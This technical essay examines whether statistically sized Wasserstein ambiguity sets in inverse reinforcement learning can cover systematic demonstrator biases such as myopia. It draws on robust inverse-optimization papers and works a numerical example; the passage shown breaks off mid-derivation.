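# Whether statistically sized ambiguity sets cover systematic demonstrator bias

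## Inferring rewards from behaviour, and guarding the inference with a set of distributions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward, whereas IRL looks for a reward that would explain the behaviour of a demonstrator, the person or agent being observed. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons for wanting such a reward. One is to build a machine that imitates the demonstrator, in which case any reward that produces a good imitation will do. The other is to learn what the demonstrator really prefers, which leaves less room for error because people often act against their own preferences.

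One way to guard the inference comes from robust optimization. The learner considers every distribution of behaviour close to the observed one, not just the observed one itself. This collection is called an ambiguity set, and most of what follows is about how large it should be and what shape it should have.

### A walk home as a decision process

Suppose a person walks home each evening past a donut shop, with a vegetarian cafe further along the road. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) studies a version of this choice on a small grid of streets. The standard formal description of such a choice is a Markov decision process (MDP). It lists the states (where the walker is, which places are open), the actions (stop at the donut shop or walk on), and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov"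 means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the route that led there.

A reward function assigns a number to each step. The donut might give its reward at once, and the cafe dinner might give part on arrival and part later. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. A reward of 10 three steps ahead is worth 7.29 now if γ = 0.9, and 1.25 if γ = 0.5. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total discounted reward.

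The value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after has its own symbol, Q(s, a). Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, write it as

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, T is the probability of moving to state s′, the sum runs over next states and the maximum over next actions.

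In IRL the learner usually knows the states, the actions and T, watches the demonstrator, and has to find r. Behaviour alone cannot determine r, since adding the same constant to every reward, for instance, changes no choice. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as fundamentally ill-posed even when the demonstrator behaves exactly as the learner assumes. A worse difficulty, which Shah and colleagues take from earlier work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, is that any reward fits any behaviour if the learner may also choose how the demonstrator plans. The learner can simply posit a planner that produces the observed actions whatever the reward is. So the learner needs an assumed behaviour model, a rule for how a demonstrator with a given reward would act.

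The usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, which Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)),

with the sum running over all available actions b. Better actions are more likely, and the parameter β sets how much more. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random; as β grows without limit, the demonstrator always takes the best action. The odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values. If stopping for a donut is worth Δ more than walking on, the walker stops with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)), which is one half at Δ = 0 and about 0.73 at βΔ = 1.

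### Errors that average out and errors that do not

The Boltzmann-rational model allows for only one kind of mistake. The demonstrator works out the value of every action correctly, then chooses with some noise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) questions whether the model captures bounded rationality at all, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would need a perfect estimate of the value function.

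Noise of this kind averages out. If the walker stops with probability 0.7, the share of stops will typically differ from 0.7 by about 4.6 percentage points over 100 evenings, and by less than half a point over 10,000. Given enough evenings, a learner with the right model and the right β can recover the difference in value between the two options to any desired accuracy.

A systematic bias is a departure from the assumed behaviour model that does not average out. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate it with a commuter who has three routes to work and takes the same inferior one four days in a row. If the learner already knows the commuter's reward, the Boltzmann-rational model treats these choices as independent errors and predicts the best route for the fifth day, whereas most people would expect the commuter to take the usual one.

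In Skalse and Abate's general formulation, R\* is the true reward, g is the real process that turns rewards into behaviour, and f is the learner's assumed model of that process. With unlimited data, the learner infers a reward R′ that satisfies f(R′) = g(R\*). If f and g are the same, R′ matches R\* except for ambiguity that behaviour can never resolve. If they differ, R′ may be a different reward that still fits the data perfectly. Villin and colleagues find a similar problem with finite samples. Their error bound for a demonstrator who departs slightly from the model has one term that shrinks with more data and another, proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality, that does not. "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias," they write. Their analysis also counts a wrong value of β as a departure, so a person whose mistakes are all random can still differ systematically from the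 model.

Myopia means giving later rewards less weight than the demonstrator's true objective gives them. Suppose the walker's true objective favours the cafe dinner, whose benefits come mostly later, but the walker stops for a donut on most evenings because the pleasure is immediate. A learner that applies the Boltzmann-rational model with the correct discount factor will infer that the donut is worth more, and observing another thousand evenings will only make it more confident. A low discount factor is not itself a bias, because someone whose true objective gives little weight to later rewards makes no mistake by stopping for the donut.

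Researchers formalise shortsightedness in more than one way. Evans and colleagues use hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 / (1 + kd), where k sets the strength of the discounting. This produces preference reversals, as when a person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. Shah and colleagues instead give their myopic agent a short planning horizon, so it pursues nearby rewards and never considers larger ones further away.

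A demonstrator's false beliefs can mislead a learner about what the demonstrator wants. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay for the AI Alignment Forum, describe someone who walks to a cafe for a drink, not knowing that it has closed. A learner that assumes the person has full knowledge may infer that they like walking. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) generalise the case by treating people as acting on an internal model of what their actions will do. Behaviour that is poor in the real world can be close to optimal under that model. Standard IRL methods cannot represent this difference because they assume that behaviour is optimal under the true task dynamics, apart from decision noise (*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, 2025).

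Real people's choices are presumably both noisy and biased. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) simulates both by making the person Boltzmann-rational about a distorted value function, so the choices scatter around the wrong centre. Lowering β makes the learner infer less from each choice but gives it no information about the direction of the bias.

### Distributions near the data

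An ambiguity set is built from the empirical distribution, which gives each of N observations a weight of 1/N. If the walker stopped on 70 of 100 evenings, the empirical distribution assigns probability 0.7 to stopping and 0.3 to walking on.

The learner needs a distance to define which other distributions are close, and much of the robust literature uses the Wasserstein distance. Each distribution can be pictured as a heap of sand spread over the possible outcomes. Moving a grain takes work equal to its mass times the distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance (of order 1, the simplest version) is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other. For example, suppose a choice has two answers, "stop" and "walk on", one unit apart. Turning a 0.7 chance of stopping into a 0.6 chance means moving 0.1 of the mass from "stop" to "walk on", over a distance of 1. The Wasserstein distance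 is therefore 0.1, the difference between the two probabilities.

An ambiguity set then consists of every distribution in a ball of some radius ε around the empirical one. Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, build such a ball from records of an agent's decisions. In inverse optimization, which is closely related to IRL, the agent solves a new problem after each external signal, and an observer tries to recover the agent's objective. For the walker, the ball is an interval, so a radius of 0.1 around 0.7 includes every stopping probability from 0.6 to 0.8. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes the general case, in which a radius of zero leaves only the empirical distribution and a large enough radius admits every possible scenario.

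Robust reinforcement learning uses the same kind of ball to protect a policy against an environment that differs slightly from the estimated one. The balls in the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surround the transition probabilities, the T of the MDP, whereas here the ball surrounds the demonstrator's behaviour.

### Picking one reward, or keeping many

An observer can use the set to pick a single reward. For each candidate, the observer computes a loss that measures how badly the candidate fits, and finds the distribution in the set that makes this loss largest. The observer then picks the candidate whose largest loss is smallest. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues use this method, as do *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (2020) and *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*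 (2025). One of the losses Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues use is the suboptimality loss, which measures how much worse the observed action is than the best available action under the candidate reward.

The walker's case illustrates the mechanics with invented numbers. One candidate reward values the donut one point above the cafe, and the other values the cafe one point above the donut. If the walker stops for a donut on 70 percent of evenings, the donut reward has an average loss of 0.3, because the walker passed up a point on the other 30 percent. The cafe reward has an average loss of 0.7. A radius of 0.1 raises the worst-case losses to 0.4 and 0.8, and the observer picks the donut reward. At a radius of 0.5, the worst-case losses are 0.8 and 1. At 0.7, both are 1, so the observer has no basis for choosing between the rewards.

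That last set is vacuous, meaning it is so wide that it leaves undecided what the inference was meant to decide. When the observer picks one reward, a set is vacuous if the worst cases no longer distinguish the candidate rewards that matter.

The other use of the set is to filter candidate rewards. The learner computes the behaviour predicted for each reward under the assumed model, and keeps the reward if that prediction lies in the set. Under the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, stopping probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8 correspond to a donut advantage Δ between about 0.41 and 1.39, so the donut is worth more than the cafe under every reward the filter keeps. Increasing the radius to 0.25 widens the interval to 0.45–0.95 and admits every Δ from about −0.20 to 2.94, including some rewards under which the cafe is worth more.

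For a filter, a set is vacuous when the remaining rewards disagree about the decision at hand. This happens well before the set admits everything. In the example, the two shops can't be ranked once the radius exceeds 0.2, even though many rewards are still excluded. Whether a set is vacuous also depends on the question. The same remaining rewards still rule out a strong preference for the cafe, which may be all someone needs to know.

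Villin and colleagues also keep a set of rewards, but they build it directly in the space of reward parameters, as an ellipsoid around the best estimate. The ellipsoid is narrower in directions where the demonstrations carry more information, and it shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. Its main guarantee assumes that the demonstrator follows the model with a known level of randomness.

### What the set has to contain

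A robust guarantee holds only for distributions inside the set. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022) studies how to choose treatments for a new population. The set's radius must be large enough to include that target population, or the bound on welfare may fail. Coverage means that the set contains its target. Reward inference has two possible targets, which differ when the demonstrator is biased.

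One is the demonstrator's real behaviour, the distribution that generates the observed choices. This is the natural target for prediction, and Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues say that an observer aims to predict the agent's responses, leaving aside measurement noise, whether or not those responses are rational. If the set contains the real distribution, the worst-case loss is an upper limit on the chosen candidate's loss on new data. This limit applies only to how well a reward fits behaviour, and a reward can fit very well and still be wrong. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A learner that concludes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 percent of the actions correctly.

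The other target is the behaviour that the true reward implies under the assumed model, which is how the walker would act if Boltzmann-rational and free of myopia and false beliefs. Nobody observes this distribution, but it matters because the filter keeps the true reward exactly when this distribution lies in the set.

The bias distance is the distance between the demonstrator's real behaviour and the behaviour that the true reward implies under the Boltzmann-rational model. If the walker really stops on 70 percent of evenings, but the true reward implies 40 percent under the model, the bias distance is 0.3. Observing more evenings brings the empirical distribution closer to the real behaviour but doesn't change the bias distance. A statistical radius does shrink as the sample grows, because it comes from a concentration bound, an inequality that limits how far a sample of a given size is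 likely to be from the distribution it was drawn from.

The question is whether a set with a statistical radius covers only the demonstrator's real behaviour or also the behaviour that the true reward implies under the assumed model. If it doesn't cover the implied behaviour, there are two candidate repairs. One is to add a floor, a part of the radius (or a permitted level of suboptimality) that stays fixed at any sample size. The other is to use a bias-aware set, whose members differ only in ways that a named bias could produce. Either repair has to make the set cover the implied behaviour without making it vacuous.

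## How the radius is computed in inverse optimization, and what it promises to contain

In inverse optimization, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues prove how large a ball must be to contain a particular distribution. Their agent, the counterpart of the demonstrator, receives a signal s, such as a list of prices, and chooses a response x from the options available at that signal. The agent minimises a cost F(s, x), which is a reward with the sign reversed. The observer knows the options, sees N pairs of signals and responses, and has to use them to find a good candidate F_θ for the cost, where θ labels the candidates.

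### Scoring a candidate

The most direct score would compare a candidate's costs with the agent's true costs. We can compute it only in a simulation, because otherwise we see only the agent's choices, which show at most which responses are best for each signal.

The predictability loss is instead the squared distance between the observed response and the nearest response that would be optimal under the candidate. It is the natural score for predicting the agent, but minimising it is NP-hard. In one test with ten-dimensional signals and responses, a solver limited to 2,000 iterations found no feasible solution when given more than ten observations.

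Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues therefore propose the suboptimality loss, which in their notation is

ℓ_θ(s, x) = F_θ(s, x) − min F_θ(s, y),

where the minimum runs over all available responses y. The loss is zero exactly when the observed response is a best one. If the candidates are linear in θ, the average loss is convex and much easier to minimise. If their costs also curve upwards by at least a fixed amount, a small suboptimality loss guarantees a small predictability loss. Costs that are linear in the response have no curvature, so the guarantee does not extend to them.

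### Minimising the worst case

In symbols, the observer's search for the smallest worst-case loss is

min over θ of max over Q in the ball of E_Q[ℓ_θ(s, x)],

where E_Q is the average under the distribution Q. The resulting value serves as a certificate, an upper limit on the chosen candidate's average future loss that holds if the ball contains the distribution of future responses.

*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026), a general optimization paper, considers losses that are piecewise linear over an unrestricted space of outcomes. For these losses, the inner maximum is the ordinary average loss plus the radius times the steepest slope of the loss. In one of the paper's test problems, a shop orders stock before it knows the demand. This added term is the same for every possible order, so a larger radius raises the certificate but doesn't change the order.

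The same thing can happen with the walker who passes the donut shop. Suppose that, of the donut and cafe rewards from before, the cafe reward is the true one. It implies stopping on 40 percent of evenings, but the myopic walker stops on 70 percent, so a radius of 0.3 is just large enough to include the implied behaviour. At that radius the worst-case loss is 0.6 for the donut reward and 1 for the cafe reward, so the observer still picks the donut reward. Covering the implied behaviour therefore lets a filter keep the true reward, but an observer who minimises the worst-case loss may still choose a different one.

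### Deriving the radius

The proof involves three distributions. P_in generates the pairs the observer records, and P̂_N is the empirical distribution of N such pairs. P_out generates the pairs on which the chosen candidate must perform well. If the observer measures everything perfectly, P_in and P_out are the same.

The Wasserstein distance W obeys the triangle inequality. Reshaping one heap of sand into another never takes more work than reshaping it into some third heap first and going on from there. Therefore

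W(P_out, P̂_N) ≤ W(P_out, P_in) + W(P_in, P̂_N).

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues bound the two terms on the right separately. They assume that the observer knows an upper bound ε0 on the distance between P_out and P_in. For the distance between P_in and the sample, they use a concentration theorem by Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin. If the observations are independent and the distribution has sufficiently light tails, this distance is at most ε_N(β) with probability at least 1 − β, where β is a failure probability that the observer chooses (unrelated to the Boltzmann parameter). Adding the two bounds shows that a ball of radius at least ε0 + ε_N(β) contains P_out with probability at least 1 − β (their Proposition 4.4).

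For large enough samples the statistical part is

ε_N(β) = (log(c₁/β) / (c₂N))^min{p/(m+n), 1/2}.

The numbers m and n are the dimensions of the signal and the response, and p is the order of the Wasserstein distance. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the dimensions and on the tails of the distribution, but not on N.

The theorem needs independent observations, but the steps within one run of a multi-step decision process like the walk are not independent, because the walker's position depends on the previous step. An observer could treat each whole evening as one observation, but it would have many more dimensions than a single step.

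### How slowly the radius shrinks

The radius ε_N shrinks no faster than N^(−1/2), so halving it takes at least four times the data. With p = 1 and a total dimension m+n greater than two, it shrinks as N^(−1/(m+n)). Halving it then takes 2¹⁰ (about 1,000) times the data in ten dimensions and about a million times in twenty.

Summers and Kamgarpour (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Bootstrap Optimization*, derive a bound with a similar term for estimated regression parameters. They call the slowdown an unavoidable curse of dimensionality, because the empirical distribution approaches the true one this slowly. They also warn that such a bound can be much larger than necessary.

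A slow rate and a loose bound can together make the radius large enough to cover a bias that is not part of the proof. By the triangle inequality, the ball is sure to contain the behaviour implied by the true reward if the radius is at least the bias distance plus the sample's distance from the real behaviour. Suppose that in ten dimensions the radius is 0.6, the sample lies 0.2 from the real behaviour, and the bias distance is 0.3. The implied behaviour is then at most 0.5 from the sample, so the ball contains it. With 1,024 times the data, the radius falls to 0.3 and the sample's distance to perhaps 0.1. The implied behaviour could then be up to 0.4 from the sample, so the ball is no longer guaranteed to contain it. With still more data, the ball is sure to exclude it, and the sample size at which this happens is easy to calculate for a simple chooser.

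A high-dimensional set can therefore cover a bias by accident until the sample becomes large. An experimenter who tested such a set on a few hundred demonstrations might find the true reward inside it and conclude that the method handles biased people. With enough additional demonstrations, the true reward would fall outside the set.

A very wide ambiguity set may be uninformative. In a proof about computational difficulty, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues place a single observation at the centre of an n-dimensional box with sides from −1 to 1, and give the ambiguity ball a radius of √n. No point in the box is further than √n from the centre, so the ball contains every distribution on the box. It would therefore cover any bias but provide no information about the agent.

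### What ε0 stands for

The constant ε0 does not depend on N, so it acts as a floor on the radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues introduce it to cover measurement noise. In their account, the agent responds optimally to the true signal, but the observer records noisy versions of both the signal and the response. The observer wants to predict the noise-free pairs, so P_out is the distribution of those pairs. An observer can know ε0 if, for instance, the noise is additive and has a known bound. In one of their simulations, noise of at most 0.1 affects each of ten response coordinates. It can't move a response by more than 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32, so ε0 = 0.32 would be a valid choice.

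Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues treat bounded rationality differently from measurement noise. A boundedly rational agent settles for a response whose cost is within δ of the lowest possible cost, which may be due to limited thought, limited computation or a failure to carry out the intended choice. They point out that an observer could easily mistake such responses for measurement noise, or the reverse. They distinguish the two by the observer's aim, which is to predict responses that include the agent's irrationality but exclude the noise.

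In the second case, P_out is the distribution of the agent's real behaviour. It equals P_in, so ε0 can be zero and the whole radius shrinks as the sample grows. The guarantee has no gap for prediction, because that distribution includes the agent's shortsighted choices.

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues also show that if there is no measurement noise, and both the radius and the failure probability shrink at suitable rates, the chosen candidates converge to those with the lowest average loss on the agent's real behaviour. If the demonstrator is biased, the candidate with the lowest loss may be a reward under which the biased behaviour looks sensible.

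The same algebra would work for recovering the true reward. Let P_out be the behaviour that the true reward implies under the assumed model. Its distance from P_in is then the bias distance, and a radius of at least the bias distance plus ε_N(β) covers it with probability at least 1 − β. The paper does not use the proposition this way. This use also needs a bound on the bias distance, which is much harder to obtain because nobody observes how the walker would act without myopia, whereas an engineer can calibrate a sensor by measuring something whose true value is known.

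### Estimating how irrational the agent is

For an observer who knows δ, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues replace the suboptimality loss with the bounded-rationality loss,

ℓ_θ(δ; s, x) = max{F_θ(s, x) − min F_θ(s, y) − δ, 0}.

A candidate now incurs no loss for a response within δ of the best one, and only the excess over δ for a worse response. An observer is unlikely to know δ in practice, so they also propose estimating it by searching over δ and θ together for the smallest δ at which some candidate makes every observed response δ-suboptimal (equation 11). They state that this works as long as there is no other imperfection, such as measurement noise or a true objective missing from the candidates.

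Even when that condition holds, the estimate can be too small. Each candidate objective has a largest loss in the data, and the estimate is the smallest of these. The true objective is one of the candidates, so the estimate cannot exceed the true objective's largest loss. The estimate can be far below that loss, because another candidate may fit the biased choices better.

To see the size of the error, suppose the donut's price changes every evening and that, under the walker's true objective, a donut is worth $1 more than walking on to the cafe. The walker should stop only when the price is below $1. Myopia makes the donut seem worth $2 more, so the walker stops whenever the price is below $2. At prices just under $2 this mistake costs almost $1, so the true δ is about 1. But a candidate objective that uses the $2 value fits every choice perfectly, so the estimated δ is zero. Observing more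 evenings at more prices only adds evidence for the $2 value.

If the walker also makes random slips that cost up to $0.30 by the walker's own distorted valuation, then over enough evenings the observer sees stops at prices up to $2.30 and refusals at prices down to $1.70. The best-fitting candidate still values the donut at $2, and the estimated δ is now 0.30. Under the true objective, stopping at $2.30 costs $1.30. Because a $2 valuation fully explains the effect of myopia, δ measures only the random slips, which no single valuation can explain.

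If the observer knew that δ was 1.30, the true valuation would fit again. So would every other valuation from $1 to $3, since each makes all the observed choices suboptimal by at most $1.30. The true valuation is at one end of this range, and the midpoint is still $2.

### The simulations with imperfect information

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues test their method on simulated agents, averaging each result over 100 random problems. Their first agent has a linear cost function and always chooses a response whose cost is within δ = 1 of the minimum. The simulation picks each response by drawing a random linear cost and minimising it over all the responses within that limit. The random cost is symmetric around zero, so the agent's errors do not favour any particular alternative objective, whereas a myopic agent's errors would all be biased in the same direction.

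They first treat these deviations as noise and test how well the inferred objective accounts for the agent's exact best responses. This is close to testing it against the behaviour that the true objective implies, but only for errors without a shared direction. With ten observations and 50 dimensions each for signal and response, the average suboptimality loss is 0.54 for the robust method and 0.62 for an earlier method, which is equivalent here to a radius of zero. With ten dimensions each, the losses are 0.12 and 0.14. The robust method has the lower loss in all 25 combinations of dimensions.

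They then generate the data in the same way but attribute the deviations to bounded rationality. The observer knows δ, uses the bounded-rationality loss, and predicts new suboptimal responses. In the largest problem, suboptimality is 0.17 with the earlier method and 0.12 with the robust one. But the earlier method ignores δ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the radius. The earlier method predicts the responses themselves slightly better in most cases, with a squared error of 1.5 against 1.6 in the largest problem.

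In another set of simulations, a consumer buys ten products at varying prices and an observer fits a quadratic utility function. When the noise makes some recorded purchases impossible, such as a negative quantity, a method with radius zero has unbounded loss, while the robust method's loss is 0.040. In this case, if the radius is too small, the ball contains no distribution over possible purchases. The best radius is usually the smallest one at which the ball contains such a distribution.

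The paper's test of model uncertainty comes closest to testing a systematic error. The consumer's true utility is a sum of square roots, which no quadratic function matches exactly, so the misfit remains however many purchases the observer sees. A positive radius lowers the suboptimality loss from 0.62 to 0.60 and the squared prediction error from 2.4 to 2.2. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues attribute the benefit to less overfitting, which is a problem of small samples. The test measures how well the observer predicts the consumer's choices, not whether the observer recovers the true utility.

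In all of these simulations, the observer chooses the radius by cross-validation rather than from Proposition 4.4. The observer tries eight values between 0.0001 and 0.5 and keeps the one that best predicts held-out responses. The radii that perform well therefore come without the proposition's coverage guarantee. The proposition would hardly be usable in the problem with 50 dimensions each for signal and response, because halving ε_N in 100 dimensions takes about 10³⁰ times the data.

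### Radars that optimize exactly

Snow and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Multi-Agent Coordinated Sensing*, apply a Wasserstein ball to a network of radars. Each radar has its own utility function, and the network chooses its signals to maximise a weighted sum of these utilities within a shared limit. The radars' target records the signals with noise and tries to infer the utilities from them.

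Snow and Krishnamurthy's naive method resembles the search for the smallest δ. It finds utilities that make the noisy signals optimal with as little slack as possible. Their robust method also considers other possible signals near the recorded ones, and minimises the largest average slack over all distributions in the ball. They run 100 simulations of three radars over five time steps, and measure error as the distance between the best joint signals under the inferred utilities and those under the true ones.

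| Method | Average error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.0627 | 0.9012 |
| Robust, radius 0.2 | 0.0687 | 0.4624 |

The robust method is about 10 percent worse on average but almost halves the worst-case error. That may suit someone who mainly fears a badly wrong answer. But the radars optimize exactly and only the recording is noisy, so the result is not evidence about biased demonstrators.

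The smaller worst-case error isn't really evidence about coverage either. Snow and Krishnamurthy set the radius to 0.2 without deriving it from the noise, which has a standard deviation of 1 in each of a signal's two coordinates. Three radars and five time steps give 30 noisy coordinates. By a rough calculation, the recorded signals are several units away from the true ones, even after allowing for a rule that keeps recorded values positive, so the ball will almost never contain the true signals. The error is presumably smaller because the robust method avoids fitting any one noisy record too closely.

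### How people choose the radius in practice

Researchers often prove a bound on the radius and then choose the radius some other way. Summers and Kamgarpour explain that the constants in their bound are hard to compute and the bound may be far too large, so in practice the radius is "better viewed as a tuning parameter". In their example, an optimization problem that depends on ten estimated parameters, treating the estimates as exact breaks a safety constraint by more than 150, when the permitted limit is 1. Raising the radius from 0 to 0.05 reduces both the violations and the value of the objective.

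Tuning the radius by hand makes sense when someone can see both sides of the trade-off, as in that simulation. In reward inference, a wrong reward can still predict behaviour well, so an observer who tunes the radius on behaviour alone cannot tell whether it is too small to cover a bias.

A newer approach is to learn the radius. In Guo's method, one model predicts the distribution at the centre of the ball, which no longer has to be the empirical distribution. A second model predicts how far that centre lies from the true distribution, using features such as the sample size, the dimension and the volatility of the data. The method then corrects the radius using a separate group of T calibration tasks. For each task, it subtracts the predicted distance from the actual one, then it sorts the differences from smallest to largest. The correction is the difference at position ⌈(T + 1)(1 − β)⌉,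 where the brackets mean rounding up.

This procedure, known as split conformal calibration, covers the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β if the new task is exchangeable with the calibration tasks, which roughly means that it could have been any one of them. For 95 percent coverage, the method needs at least 19 calibration tasks. With fewer, the formula gives an infinite radius, as happened in Guo's main test on financial data, which had 12.

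On 25,000 stock-ordering tasks, the calibrated sets contained the true distribution 95.5 percent of the time, compared with 91.1 percent for balls around the empirical distribution whose radius was set by resampling. But the decisions based on the calibrated sets were worse, with an average regret of 1.22 against 0.68. On simulated investment portfolios, calibration raised containment, as judged by an approximate measure of distance, from 80.9 to 95.3 percent, but the decisions did not detectably improve.

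Calibration also failed when the model used to predict the set's centre was wrong. Guo trained a model to predict distributions from background information. On tasks like those in training, the calibrated sets contained the true distribution 94.7 percent of the time, again by an approximate measure. When the model was deliberately misspecified, coverage fell to 19.4 percent, and an added safety margin raised it only to 33.2 percent. Sets centred on the empirical distribution did better, at 68.9 percent, but were still well below the 95 percent target.

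Even a well-calibrated radius of this kind targets the demonstrator's real behaviour, because the second model learns the distance to the distribution that generates the data. That distance is unknown in ordinary applications, and Guo notes that learning it takes simulated tasks with known distributions, repeated environments, or a substitute measure with a controlled error. To learn a radius that also covers the behaviour implied by the true reward, an observer would need calibration tasks on which the demonstrator's reward is already known.

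## A shortsighted chooser, worked with numbers

The triangle inequality gives an upper limit on the sample size at which a shrinking ball stops containing the behaviour that the true reward implies. The proof and example below are original calculations, except where the text names a source.

### When the set loses the true reward

Let P be the demonstrator's real behaviour, P\* the behaviour that the true reward implies under the assumed model, and P̂_N the empirical distribution of N observations. The bias distance is b = d(P, P\*), where d is any distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

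A statistical radius ε_N comes with a guarantee that d(P̂_N, P) ≤ ε_N with probability at least 1 − β, where β is again the failure probability. The ball then contains the real behaviour, which *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) lists as one of the prerequisites for performing well on new data. Whenever this happens,

d(P̂_N, P\*) ≥ d(P, P\*) − d(P̂_N, P) ≥ b − ε_N.

If the radius ε_N is less than half the bias distance b, then b − ε_N is greater than ε_N. In that case, with probability at least 1 − β, P\* lies outside the ball and the filter discards the true reward. Raising the confidence level only delays this, because the radius still shrinks to zero.

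The set can also exclude the true reward earlier, since b/2 is only the point at which exclusion is guaranteed. A smaller radius makes this happen sooner. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) points out that guarantees about performance on new data can hold at radii below the one needed to contain the data-generating distribution, but using such a radius makes the set even less likely to include P\*.

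### One question about waiting

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of θ three steps later, where the true θ is 2. The person's true objective has a discount factor of 0.95 per step, but the person chooses as if it were 0.7. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) also simulates one form of myopia by lowering the discount factor.

The learner knows that the immediate reward is 1 and assumes a Boltzmann-rational chooser with discount factor 0.95. It also knows the choice sharpness κ, which is 2. (This is the Boltzmann parameter, renamed because β is the failure probability here.) The only unknown is θ. For a discount factor γ, the probability of choosing the late reward is

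P(late) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(θγ³ − 1))).

With θ = 2 and γ = 0.95, the late reward is worth 1.715 at the moment of choice, and the model predicts that the person will choose it 80.7 percent of the time. With γ = 0.7, it seems worth only 0.686, and the person actually chooses it 34.8 percent of the time. The bias distance b is therefore 0.459.

As the data grow, the learner's estimate of θ approaches 0.80, the value that makes 0.95³ × θ equal to 0.686. The learner concludes that the person would prefer the early reward even if both arrived at once, although the late one is worth twice as much.

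Hoeffding's inequality, a standard concentration bound, gives the radius. For N independent choices, the observed share differs from the true probability by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2Nε²). Setting this bound to 0.05 gives ε_N = √(ln 40 / (2N)), or about 1.358/√N. The radius is below b/2 when N exceeds 2 ln 40 / b² = 35.04, so 36 choices are enough to guarantee exclusion with 95 percent confidence.

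The guarantee is conservative. The exact binomial probability that the set excludes θ = 2 is 99.7 percent at 36 choices and already about 61 percent at nine.

A milder bias takes more choices to show. If the person acts on a discount factor of 0.9, they choose the late reward 71.4 percent of the time, and the bias distance falls to 0.093, about a fifth of its value under the stronger bias. The inferred θ tends to 1.70. Exclusion is guaranteed only from 861 choices, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the bias distance.

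The next table lists the values of θ that pass the filter when the observed share equals its expected value. The true value of θ is always 2.

| Choices | Radius | Surviving θ, person uses 0.7 | Surviving θ, person uses 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.607 | below 2.95 | above −0.07 |
| 10 | 0.429 | below 1.90 | above 0.63 |
| 36 | 0.226 | 0.01 to 1.34 | 1.14 to 2.78 |
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.40 to 1.13 | 1.35 to 2.18 |
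| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.69 to 0.91 | 1.58 to 1.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 1.66 to 1.74 |

With five choices, the set includes the true θ but is so wide that it rules out almost nothing, and it contains values both above and below 1. For the strongly myopic person, from 280 choices onward, every value left in the set is below 1, although the true θ is above 1.

For the mildly myopic person, the set also excludes the true objective after 216 choices if the share equals its expected value, but the practical harm is smaller. Under the true objective, a reward of 2 is worth waiting up to 13 steps for. A learner that uses θ = 1.70 would wait up to 10 steps, so its advice is wrong only for delays of 11 to 13 steps.

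A discount error of either size is easy to make. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that published estimates of how people discount future rewards vary fairly widely.

### Silent and detectable bias

The learner cannot detect the mistake from its data, because a chooser with discount factor 0.95 and θ = 0.80 would also take the late reward 34.8 percent of the time. We call a bias silent if some wrong reward reproduces the biased behaviour exactly under the assumed model, and detectable if no candidate reward does.

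The distinction between silent and detectable biases corresponds to a condition in Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness, which requires that the real process never produce behaviour that is impossible under the learner's model. Silent biases meet this condition, but detectable ones don't. When it fails, no reward fits the behaviour, and what the learner infers depends on details of the algorithm.

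Whether a bias is silent depends on which rewards are candidates as well as on the person. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that the Boltzmann-rational model can produce any policy that gives every action a positive probability, provided the rewards are unrestricted. The reason is short. Take any such policy π and set Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) / κ. Then define the reward as

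r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′).

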